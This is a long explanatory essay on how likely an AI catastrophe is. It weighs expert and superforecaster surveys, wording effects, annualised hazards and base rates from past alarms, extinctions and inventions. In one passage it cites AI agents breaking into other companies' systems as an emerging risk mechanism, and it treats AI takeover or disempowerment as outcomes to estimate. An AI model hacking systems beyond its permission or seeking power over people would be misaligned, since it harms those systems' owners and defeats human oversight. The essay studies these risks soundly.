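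These error rates don't apply to every confident claim. The tournament's organisers chose hard questions, leaving out events with a probability below 10% or above 90%. Someone who is certain that no asteroid will destroy London tomorrow has far less than a 16% chance of being wrong. The studies mainly show that people are wrong fairly often when they are certain about questions that other informed people consider open. The danger of AI is such a question, although a catastrophe in any given year may be far less likely than the events in these studies.

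The results also give reason to doubt predictions of disaster, because Tetlock's experts tended to overestimate the chances of rare events and of change in general, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. However, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

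The physicist Ernest Rutherford is a well-known example of misplaced scientific confidence. In September 1933 he told the British Association that hopes of getting energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine", as the Ashburton Guardian reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933). Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford reasoned soundly about the experiments he was discussing, which fired beams of protons at atoms and used far more energy than they released. He missed that a neutron could split an atom and free more neutrons, which would then split other atoms without any beam. He also took the danger seriously. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as understanding the atom's energy better than anyone and fearing its release before people had learned to live in peace.

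The Rutherford story and the Castle Bravo test are famous because the experts were so wrong, so soon. Few people collect the cases where a physicist called something impossible and has been right so far, as with perpetual motion machines. Famous failures show how an expert's argument can go wrong, but not how often this happens. To measure that, someone has to record predictions before the outcomes are known, as Tetlock did.

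### The same limit applies to doom

Near-certain predictions of disaster have the same problem. Suppose an argument implies a 99.99% chance of doom, the figure Axios attributed to Roman Yampolskiy. If we are 95% sure the argument is sound, and think the risk would be 10% if it were not, the total risk is 0.9999 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 95.5%. The chance of avoiding doom rises from 0.01% to 4.5%. If we are only 80% sure, the total risk falls to 82%. To keep it at 99.9% or higher, we would have to believe the chance of a flaw was at most one in a thousand.

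A long argument for doom can also fail at many steps. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant objects that the doomsday scenario needs several assumptions beyond fast progress. If an argument has five necessary steps and each is 95% likely to hold, all five hold only 77% of the time. If a step fails, disaster might still come by another route, but the argument no longer justifies near-certainty.

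The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If an argument implies a 33% risk, and we assume a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, the overall risk is still about 30%.

Applying the correction twice would also be a mistake. The formula adjusts the figure that an argument implies, but some people may have already allowed for their own mistakes before giving a number. Jensen Huang's "0%" can't include an allowance for error, while Yampolskiy's 99.99% might, but only if he has almost no doubt about his argument.

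### Where do the numbers come from?

The obvious objection is that nobody has a method for estimating the chance that an argument is wrong, or the risk if it is. The answer depends heavily on both guesses, as the example of an argument that implies a one in a million risk shows:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk | Multiple of the argument's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
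| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | about 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% | about 500 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0011% | about 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | about 2 |

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The totals in the table differ by a factor of 2,500, so the formula is a poor way to estimate AI risk.

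The formula is more useful for working out what a confident person must believe. Anyone who says the risk is below one in a million, but grants that it would be 5% if the argument for safety failed, is claiming that the argument has less than a one in 50,000 chance of failing. Ord and his co-authors applied the formula this way to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that a flaw would mean the end of the world would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could assume a figure that low without further argument.

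Another objection is that the same step could make any absurd risk look serious. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so perhaps we should never drop one. Ord and his co-authors reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so holding on to it is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, and the two risks cancel out.

This works for pencils, but many alarming stories include some kind of mechanism. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) warn that without a way to screen out far-fetched stories, any vocal group could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. This screening depends on judgements of probability, and they concede that as events become rarer, the methods used to find and train superforecasters will probably improve these judgements less and less, until the improvement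 is almost nothing.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* says the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. But anyone can claim a large probability, so this reply only works if the people making the claims have good reasons. The case for taking AI more seriously than the pencil is that parts of a mechanism are already visible, such as agents that break into other companies' systems. This justifies some risk in the second term of the formula, but it isn't enough to choose between 5% and 0.1%.

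Ord and his co-authors also apply the objection to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and we should take reports at face value, there is still a 10% chance that it is right. In an example where the method raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the average weighted by those chances is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

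### What does uncertainty favour?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks our ignorance about AI is a reason to worry less. He argues that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that an existential catastrophe is one "distant possibility" among many. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander says this amounts to arguing that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached the Earth, he says, we would have no idea what to expect, but we would not conclude that we were safe. We also couldn't list a hundred things the aliens might do, including killing us, and put the risk at 1%, because the hundred things aren't equally likely.

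Alexander is right about this, but ignorance doesn't support a high estimate either. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule gives contradictory answers when there are more than two possibilities. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good future would each get 50%, for a total of 150%. Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI. He puts the risk at 33% and says any estimate other than 50% needs a specific argument to support it.

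Doubt about an argument moves us towards whatever we would believe without it. If the argument implies almost no risk, doubting it will nearly always raise our estimate, because there is hardly any room to lower it, while doubting an argument for near-certain doom will nearly always lower our estimate. How far we should move depends on the risk if the argument fails, which we can't work out from our uncertainty alone. Cowen would need evidence that this risk is low, and people who predict doom would need evidence that it is high.

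## What probabilities do experts and skilled forecasters give, and by when?

Since 2022, several teams have asked thousands of people who study AI or have a good forecasting record how likely an AI disaster is. The median estimates are 1% or less for a catastrophe by 2030 and between 2% and 12% for one by 2100. But individual answers differ enormously, and the medians depend on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

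### AI researchers in 2023

The often-quoted figure of 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The group wrote to everyone it could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. It reached about 18,500 people in October 2023 and offered most of them $50 to take part. In all, 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

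Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The team wrote three versions of the question and assigned them at random:

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
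| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. A writer can therefore pick a mild or an alarming figure from the same answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the mean of 14.4%. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagreed. On the question about AI advances with no deadline, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle half of the answers was 19 points wide, so at least a quarter of those respondents must have answered 19% or more.

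Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the long-run effects on humanity if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. On this question, 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% on the three versions in the table. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

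The survey didn't include a question about disaster by 2030, so it can't directly test a claim like Jensen Huang's. It is also getting old. AI Impacts repeated it in 2024, but in 2025 Grace's *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer a probability of catastrophe from that preference, because a researcher might want to slow down because of a 1% risk, or press ahead despite a 10% risk if the benefits seemed worth it.

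### Forecasts with dates

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave forecasts for 2030, as well as 2050 and 2100. They also worked much harder than survey respondents. Hadshar describes teams of superforecasters and experts debating from June to October, writing out their reasons and revising their numbers. Only about 30 of the 89 experts specialised in AI, so the "AI expert" medians come from a small group.

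The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys, provides more recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also covered smaller harms and government restrictions. The panel used the same threshold for catastrophe as the tournament, but its forecasts are conditional on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

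| Forecasters (median) | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Catastrophe | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
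| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. In 2022, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and fifty times as likely by 2030.

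Combining the panel's forecasts into one number requires a probability for each scenario. With a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.3% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. The slow scenario looks less plausible than it did in June, because AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is more than a capable assistant. The rapid scenario is still demanding, because it requires AI to master physical work within four years.

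As in the AI Impacts survey, answers varied widely around the medians. Among all the tournament's superforecasters and experts, the middle 90% of non-zero answers for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Different expectations about the speed of progress explain little of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI had arrived by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. (These medians differ slightly from those in the table because not everyone took part in the later survey.) Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what AGI would do, or how people would respond to it.

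Because nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the winner, the organisers rewarded participants for accurately predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Participants who were good at this tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts.

People who predict others' opinions well may have better judgement in general, which would be a reason to trust the lower numbers. But this top fifth included only five AI experts. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together. Their skill at predicting one another may be weak evidence of how well they forecast AI.

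### Did worried people answer more often?

If people who fear AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, the results will overstate how worried the field is. In early 2024, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections of this kind to the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email, and noted that AI Impacts had not invited researchers from the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with AI risk among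 its priorities.

Grace replies that few people can have reacted as Dietterich did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Much of the survey's funding went to paying respondents, to encourage people with no special interest in the topic to take part.

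Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to answer a survey in order to publicise it, so committed worriers can't be the reason for the 5%. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Among the exceptions, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to give higher risks, which would have made the overall estimate slightly too low.

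None of this shows what the 85% who did not respond believe. But even if all of them put the risk at zero, about 1,560 published AI researchers, or about 8% of everyone AI Impacts reached, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, assuming that machines eventually outperform people at everything. The survey therefore refutes the claim that no serious AI researcher is worried. It is weaker evidence that the median for the whole field is 5%, although Grace's checks make a much lower figure unlikely.

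Self-selection has a much larger effect among people who have gathered because of the topic. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for a similar question at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University.

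The AI safety leaders have probably studied the arguments more closely than most AI researchers, so their estimate deserves some weight. But many entered the field because they already thought the risk was high, and the organisers invited people partly for their interest in such risks. A survey of people who had looked into AI risk and decided to work on something else would probably give a lower estimate. Some leaders also stressed the difference between the two outcomes in the question, including one who put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

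### How much does the wording matter?

Two medians in the AI Impacts survey are a clear sign that its probabilities are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broader question. Each person saw only one of the questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and found the same gap in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine.

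The same researchers were also inconsistent about AI progress. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Anyone who relies on the survey for the timing of AI risk has to choose between them.

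An experiment with college graduates produced a far larger effect. Its organisers, who also ran the tournament, gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". These participants' estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages without the examples. If AI researchers were equally sensitive to how the question is asked, their median of 5% would be very weak evidence about the actual risk.

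Grace doubts that they are. She argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher answers, although they had presumably come across other small probabilities. These are good reasons to think that the 5% was sincere, but they don't show that it was accurate. It is also unclear which version of the experiment was more misleading, because an example of a tiny risk can lower people's estimates and a percentage scale may raise them.

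The tournament's background material may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction was fairly close to that, at 3%, but the superforecasters read the same list and their median was 0.38%.

Surveys sometimes use similar terms for different outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds. The experts gave each of 18 types of AI risk, out of 24, at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" results within five years if policies stayed as they were. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%.

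An expert could agree with both these figures and the panel's 1% or less by 2030, because "catastrophic" in the Delphi study could mean a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost enough to meet the financial threshold. The study is evidence that many experts expect serious harm soon, but it can't be compared with the other surveys.

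Organisers can also misdescribe their own results. After an early wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked panellists to predict how the panel would judge the pace of progress when 2030 came. The institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out the difference.

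### Who is an expert on this question?

AI researchers understand the technology best, but catastrophic risk also depends on biology, war, politics and how institutions react to warnings. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual forecasting skill. Dietterich told Scientific American that most people who answer such surveys are probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction or what the AI would be able to do.

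The tournament avoided some of these problems, since its participants had months to discuss mechanisms and a reason to think carefully. If hasty answers had been the main cause of disagreement, the two groups should have moved closer together. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. At the end, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was still more than five times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was eight times as high.

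Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because nobody could soon prove them wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not the near future, and overestimated how much others worried about AI in the long run. These findings should lower confidence in the highest long-range estimates. The superforecasters' record doesn't settle which long-range estimates are right, because they earned it on short-range questions, and the tournament's early results favoured neither high nor low estimates of long-run risk.

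Estimates from AI systems can't settle this disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers that 241 models gave to the AI Impacts question in November 2026. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models had probably learned from the same published estimates, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so treating their answers as new evidence would mean counting the human surveys twice.

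### What do the estimates imply about the next few years?

Most confident denials concern the next few years, while most surveys ask about a century or set no deadline. Converting the long-term forecasts to annual risks allows a comparison. The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI between 2022 and 2100. If the annual risk is constant over those 78 years, it is about 0.04%, or 0.2% over five years. On the same assumption, the AI researchers' 5% within 100 years is about 0.05% a year, or 0.26% over five years. People with these views could say they were more than 99% sure that no such disaster would happen in the next five years.

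The AI safety leaders could not be that sure. Their estimate of a 25% risk before 2100 implies about 0.38% a year and 1.9% over five years, which would leave them about 98% sure that no catastrophe would occur in those five years. Evan Hubinger's estimate is higher, at roughly 4% by the end of 2030.

For forecasters who gave several dates, there is no need to assume a constant hazard. The hazard in each period follows from how much the cumulative probability rises. These figures are rough, because the median forecasts for different dates may come from different people:

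| Forecasters | Outcome | Yearly hazard until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0025% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Catastrophe | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
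| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Catastrophe | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

In 2022, AI experts and superforecasters both expected the hazard to jump after 2030. The hazard of catastrophe rises about fivefold in the AI experts' forecasts and nearly thirtyfold in the superforecasters'. Assuming a constant hazard therefore overstates the near-term risk they expected. For the AI experts, it would imply a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2030, about fifteen times the 0.02% they gave. A hazard that doubled every ten years and added up to 3% by 2100 would give about 0.01% by 2030, which is much closer to their forecast.

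In the panel's rapid scenario, by contrast, the yearly hazard is already as high before 2030 as in the two decades after it, presumably because the dangerous systems would arrive sooner. The risk over the next few years therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The AI safety leaders' median date for AGI was 2033, so they may also expect much of the danger early. If half of their total hazard were spread evenly over the ten years after the survey, the risk over the first five years would be about 7% rather than 1.9%.

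The statement "I am 99% sure that AI will cause no catastrophe by 2030" is thus consistent with every median in the table, though only just in the rapid scenario. The remaining 1% may still matter, since it amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.01% amounts to 80,000. Huang's "0%" is close to the superforecasters' number, but it rules out even a 0.01% risk.

A denial without a date is much harder to compare with the forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun's estimate of AI doom as below 0.01%. If he meant a catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters would have almost agreed with him. If he meant one by 2100, his figure was less than 1/200 of theirs. Warnings can be just as hard to compare. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful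 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People differ on whether 1% is meaningful, so it is unclear whether he disagrees with the panel.

The claim that AI will never pose any risk contradicts every median at every horizon, although at least one in twenty of the AI researchers and seven people in the tournament answered 0%. Even committed sceptics may expect a bad outcome eventually. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group gave a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of outcomes, including major falls in population and very low well-being, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%.

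## What do past technologies, extinctions and failed alarms suggest as a starting probability?

Survey answers rest on personal judgement, so many sceptics prefer to start from history. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once seen "everything from trains to electricity" as the end of the world. Such remarks rely on induction: the many past predictions that a technology would destroy civilisation or humanity have all failed, so the prediction about AI will probably fail too.

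Past predictions of human extinction have all been wrong, but that record was guaranteed because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct one. Past cases are still a sensible starting point, though the probability they suggest depends on which ones count as similar to AI.

### Which alarms are comparable?

Trains and electricity are poor examples of failed alarms about catastrophe, because the fears were about local harm and there is little sign that anyone credible expected either to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals, wrongly, that the speed and jolting of trains drove passengers insane. In New York, people reasonably demanded that companies bury their electric cables after a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, died in the tangle of wires above a street.

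Other versions of the argument rely on past fears about job losses. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives unemployment as its best example of exaggerated fear, and goes back to the Luddites, who opposed factory machinery in the early nineteenth century. Mistaken predictions about jobs may be evidence about the next forecast of mass unemployment, but they provide very little evidence about extinction.

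Religious prophecies would make the list of failed alarms much longer, but there seems to be little reason to count them against computer scientists' warnings about software. The prophecies usually predicted that God would transform the world, and they offered no physical mechanism that anyone could test.

Warnings from specialists about their own field are a closer match for AI, where many specialists are themselves worried, and their record is mixed. Scientists were right that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The physicist Leo Szilard warned in 1950 about "cobalt bombs" that could cover the Earth in lasting radiation, but nobody built one. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth doesn't count here, because physicists were reassuring the public.

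### Do technological alarms follow a social pattern?

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case for scepticism. He argues that popular fear of a technological apocalypse began after the First World War and has since moved from aerial bombing to nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

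He describes a common sequence. Intellectuals identify something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then use looser assumptions to vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though usually no one has refuted the original argument.

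If Landau-Taylor is right, public alarm is weak evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety. Suppose widespread alarm follows 90% of real dangers and 60% of imaginary ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so alarm should slightly raise our estimate of the danger. It would lower our estimate only if alarm followed real dangers less often than imaginary ones, which he doesn't claim. He says we need to evaluate each prediction separately on its technical merits, and he accepts that technology's destructive power has grown since 1918.

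His examples also show why the size of the predicted disaster matters. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. The war came seven years later and, by Landau-Taylor's estimate, killed about 7% of Europe's population. Baldwin overstated the damage, but anyone who had dismissed him as an alarmist would have been badly unprepared for the war.

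### Ignored warnings and prevented disasters

Scott Alexander answers the cruder version of the argument in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to someone who had argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too. Alexander points out that one false alarm proves almost nothing, since everyone already knew that false alarms happen. It proves even less if the person telling the story went looking for false alarms. (Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and some revolutionaries did organise in them.)

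Alexander lists dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. He argues that anyone using past panics as a guide must first show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. However, an ignored danger counts against this use of past panics only if somebody warned of it. A danger that nobody worried about shows that people can miss dangers, but not how often alarms are right.

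Alexander's examples also fall far short of a catastrophe in the sense used here. Tobacco has killed a great many people, but over many decades. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The argument from failed alarms is therefore weak against the claim that AI will do serious harm, but stronger against the claim that it will kill a large share of humanity.

Prevention makes the record of failed alarms harder to interpret. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated the year 2000 as 1900. Programmers had worked on this "Y2K" problem for more than a decade before the public noticed it. Governments spent billions on repairs, and the United States and Russia cooperated to stop faulty warning systems from setting off a nuclear war. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people came to see Y2K as a needless panic.

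Because people had acted on the warning, the quiet new year doesn't show whether it was false or the repairs prevented a disaster. To find out, we would have to compare organisations that fixed their software with similar ones that didn't.

Several of Landau-Taylor's cases have the same problem. He writes that industry was able to solve pollution in the normal course of its work, but also that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law. City smog cleared and manufacturers replaced CFCs partly because people had raised the alarm. To support the claim that "it has always been fine before", a fair count would need to list warnings that led to action separately, and record how bad each predicted outcome was, when it was due and who predicted it.

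### Four places to look for a base rate

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff gathered many sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and worked out how often something comparable to extinction had happened in each. Depending on how he combined the sets, the estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He calls the exercise rough and offers the numbers as a starting point to adjust in light of other arguments.

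The table shows his fifty-year figures for four of the classes.

| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that none has caused it so far | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known extinction risks | Chance that asteroids, biological attacks and similar threats kill everyone | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
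| Product defects | Share of cars, drugs and meat with a serious defect, or the chance that a defect kills | 0.00000002% to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

Freitas-Groff trusts the first class most. About half of all species of megafauna, or large animals, died out within some thousands of years of meeting humans. If humans are the only relevant case, the base rate is 50%. But the seven other species of great ape are also intelligent and have caused no extinctions that he knows of. Averaged over all eight species, the rate is about 6%. Averaged over roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. These estimates use the same extinction record and differ only in which species count as intelligent.

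He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. Humans caused almost no extinctions in their first fifty years, which would suggest a risk near zero. But a superhuman AI might do as much thinking in fifty years as humanity did over many thousands of years. He gave each assumption half the weight.

Many arguments about AI risk rest on claims about intelligence, so it is reasonable to test them on animals. One pattern in the extinction data fits the worry about a sudden AI takeoff. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived abruptly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

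But humans differ from giant sloths. We are numerous, eat almost anything and live nearly everywhere, which makes us harder to wipe out. We would also be building AI ourselves, which could make us safer if we design it well.

Product defects are a much less informative reference class, and Freitas-Groff ranks them near the bottom. Manufacturers or regulators eventually recall 58.5% of American car models, while the chance of dying from contaminated meat is about one in five billion. The class gives no basis for deciding which of these a dangerous fault in a superhuman AI would more closely resemble.

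The known extinction risks give the lowest starting probabilities, but most of those risks are accidents or natural events. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that wanted people dead might look for survivors, so he thinks these figures are probably too low for AI. But scientists have worked out how an asteroid could kill everyone, while the mechanism for AI is more speculative.

The method of averaging matters as much as the choice of reference class. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff gets 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, a more than hundredfold difference.

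If we think one of the classes is the right guide but don't know which, we should use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, for the same reason that Ord and his co-authors gave weight to the chance that a safety argument is wrong. Most of the resulting estimate then comes from the class with the highest risk, even if that class has only a small chance of being the right one. The geometric mean makes more sense if each class is a noisy measurement of the same quantity. It is far from obvious which description fits classes such as megafauna and car recalls.

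Most of the fifty-year figures cover the period after superhuman AI arrives, which had not yet happened in 2023. A forecast for 2070 should therefore be lower, because such AI may arrive late or never.

He also estimated the share of the world's resources that AI would control, and got averages of 16% to 26%, far above his averages for extinction. He takes this as a sign that permanent disempowerment is more likely than extinction. That may be right, but AI's share of resources is a loose proxy for the probability of disempowerment. Government spending, for example, is about 44% of the American economy, but that figure isn't the probability that Americans have permanently lost control of their future.

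### What do earlier inventions show?

The class of earlier inventions is closest to the argument from failed alarms. Suppose n past inventions looked as if they might cause extinction, and none did. We can't estimate the risk from the next one as 0 divided by n, or zero, because the same method would make us certain of safety after a single harmless invention.

The usual remedy is to start with a prior, a spread of belief about the risk before looking at the cases. Freitas-Groff uses one called Beta(0.5, 0.5). It works as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a non-extinction. After n real cases without an extinction, the estimate is:

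estimated risk = 0.5 / (n + 1)

He counted the cases in three ways. When he grouped inventions into distinct categories, he had 9, which gives 5%. When he counted each threatening invention separately, he had 81, which gives 0.6%. For the third count, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly link to extinction to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as threatening. He got about 7, which gives 6%.

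All three estimates use the same history, yet the risk they give differs tenfold. Whether to count the hydrogen bomb separately from the atomic bomb is partly a matter of taste, and each extra case lowers the estimated risk from AI.

The prior matters even more. The table compares his choice with two others. Beta(1, 1) treats every level of risk as equally likely, and Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts from an average risk of 1%.

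| Prior | Average risk before any cases | After 7 safe inventions | After 81 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.13% | 0.012% |

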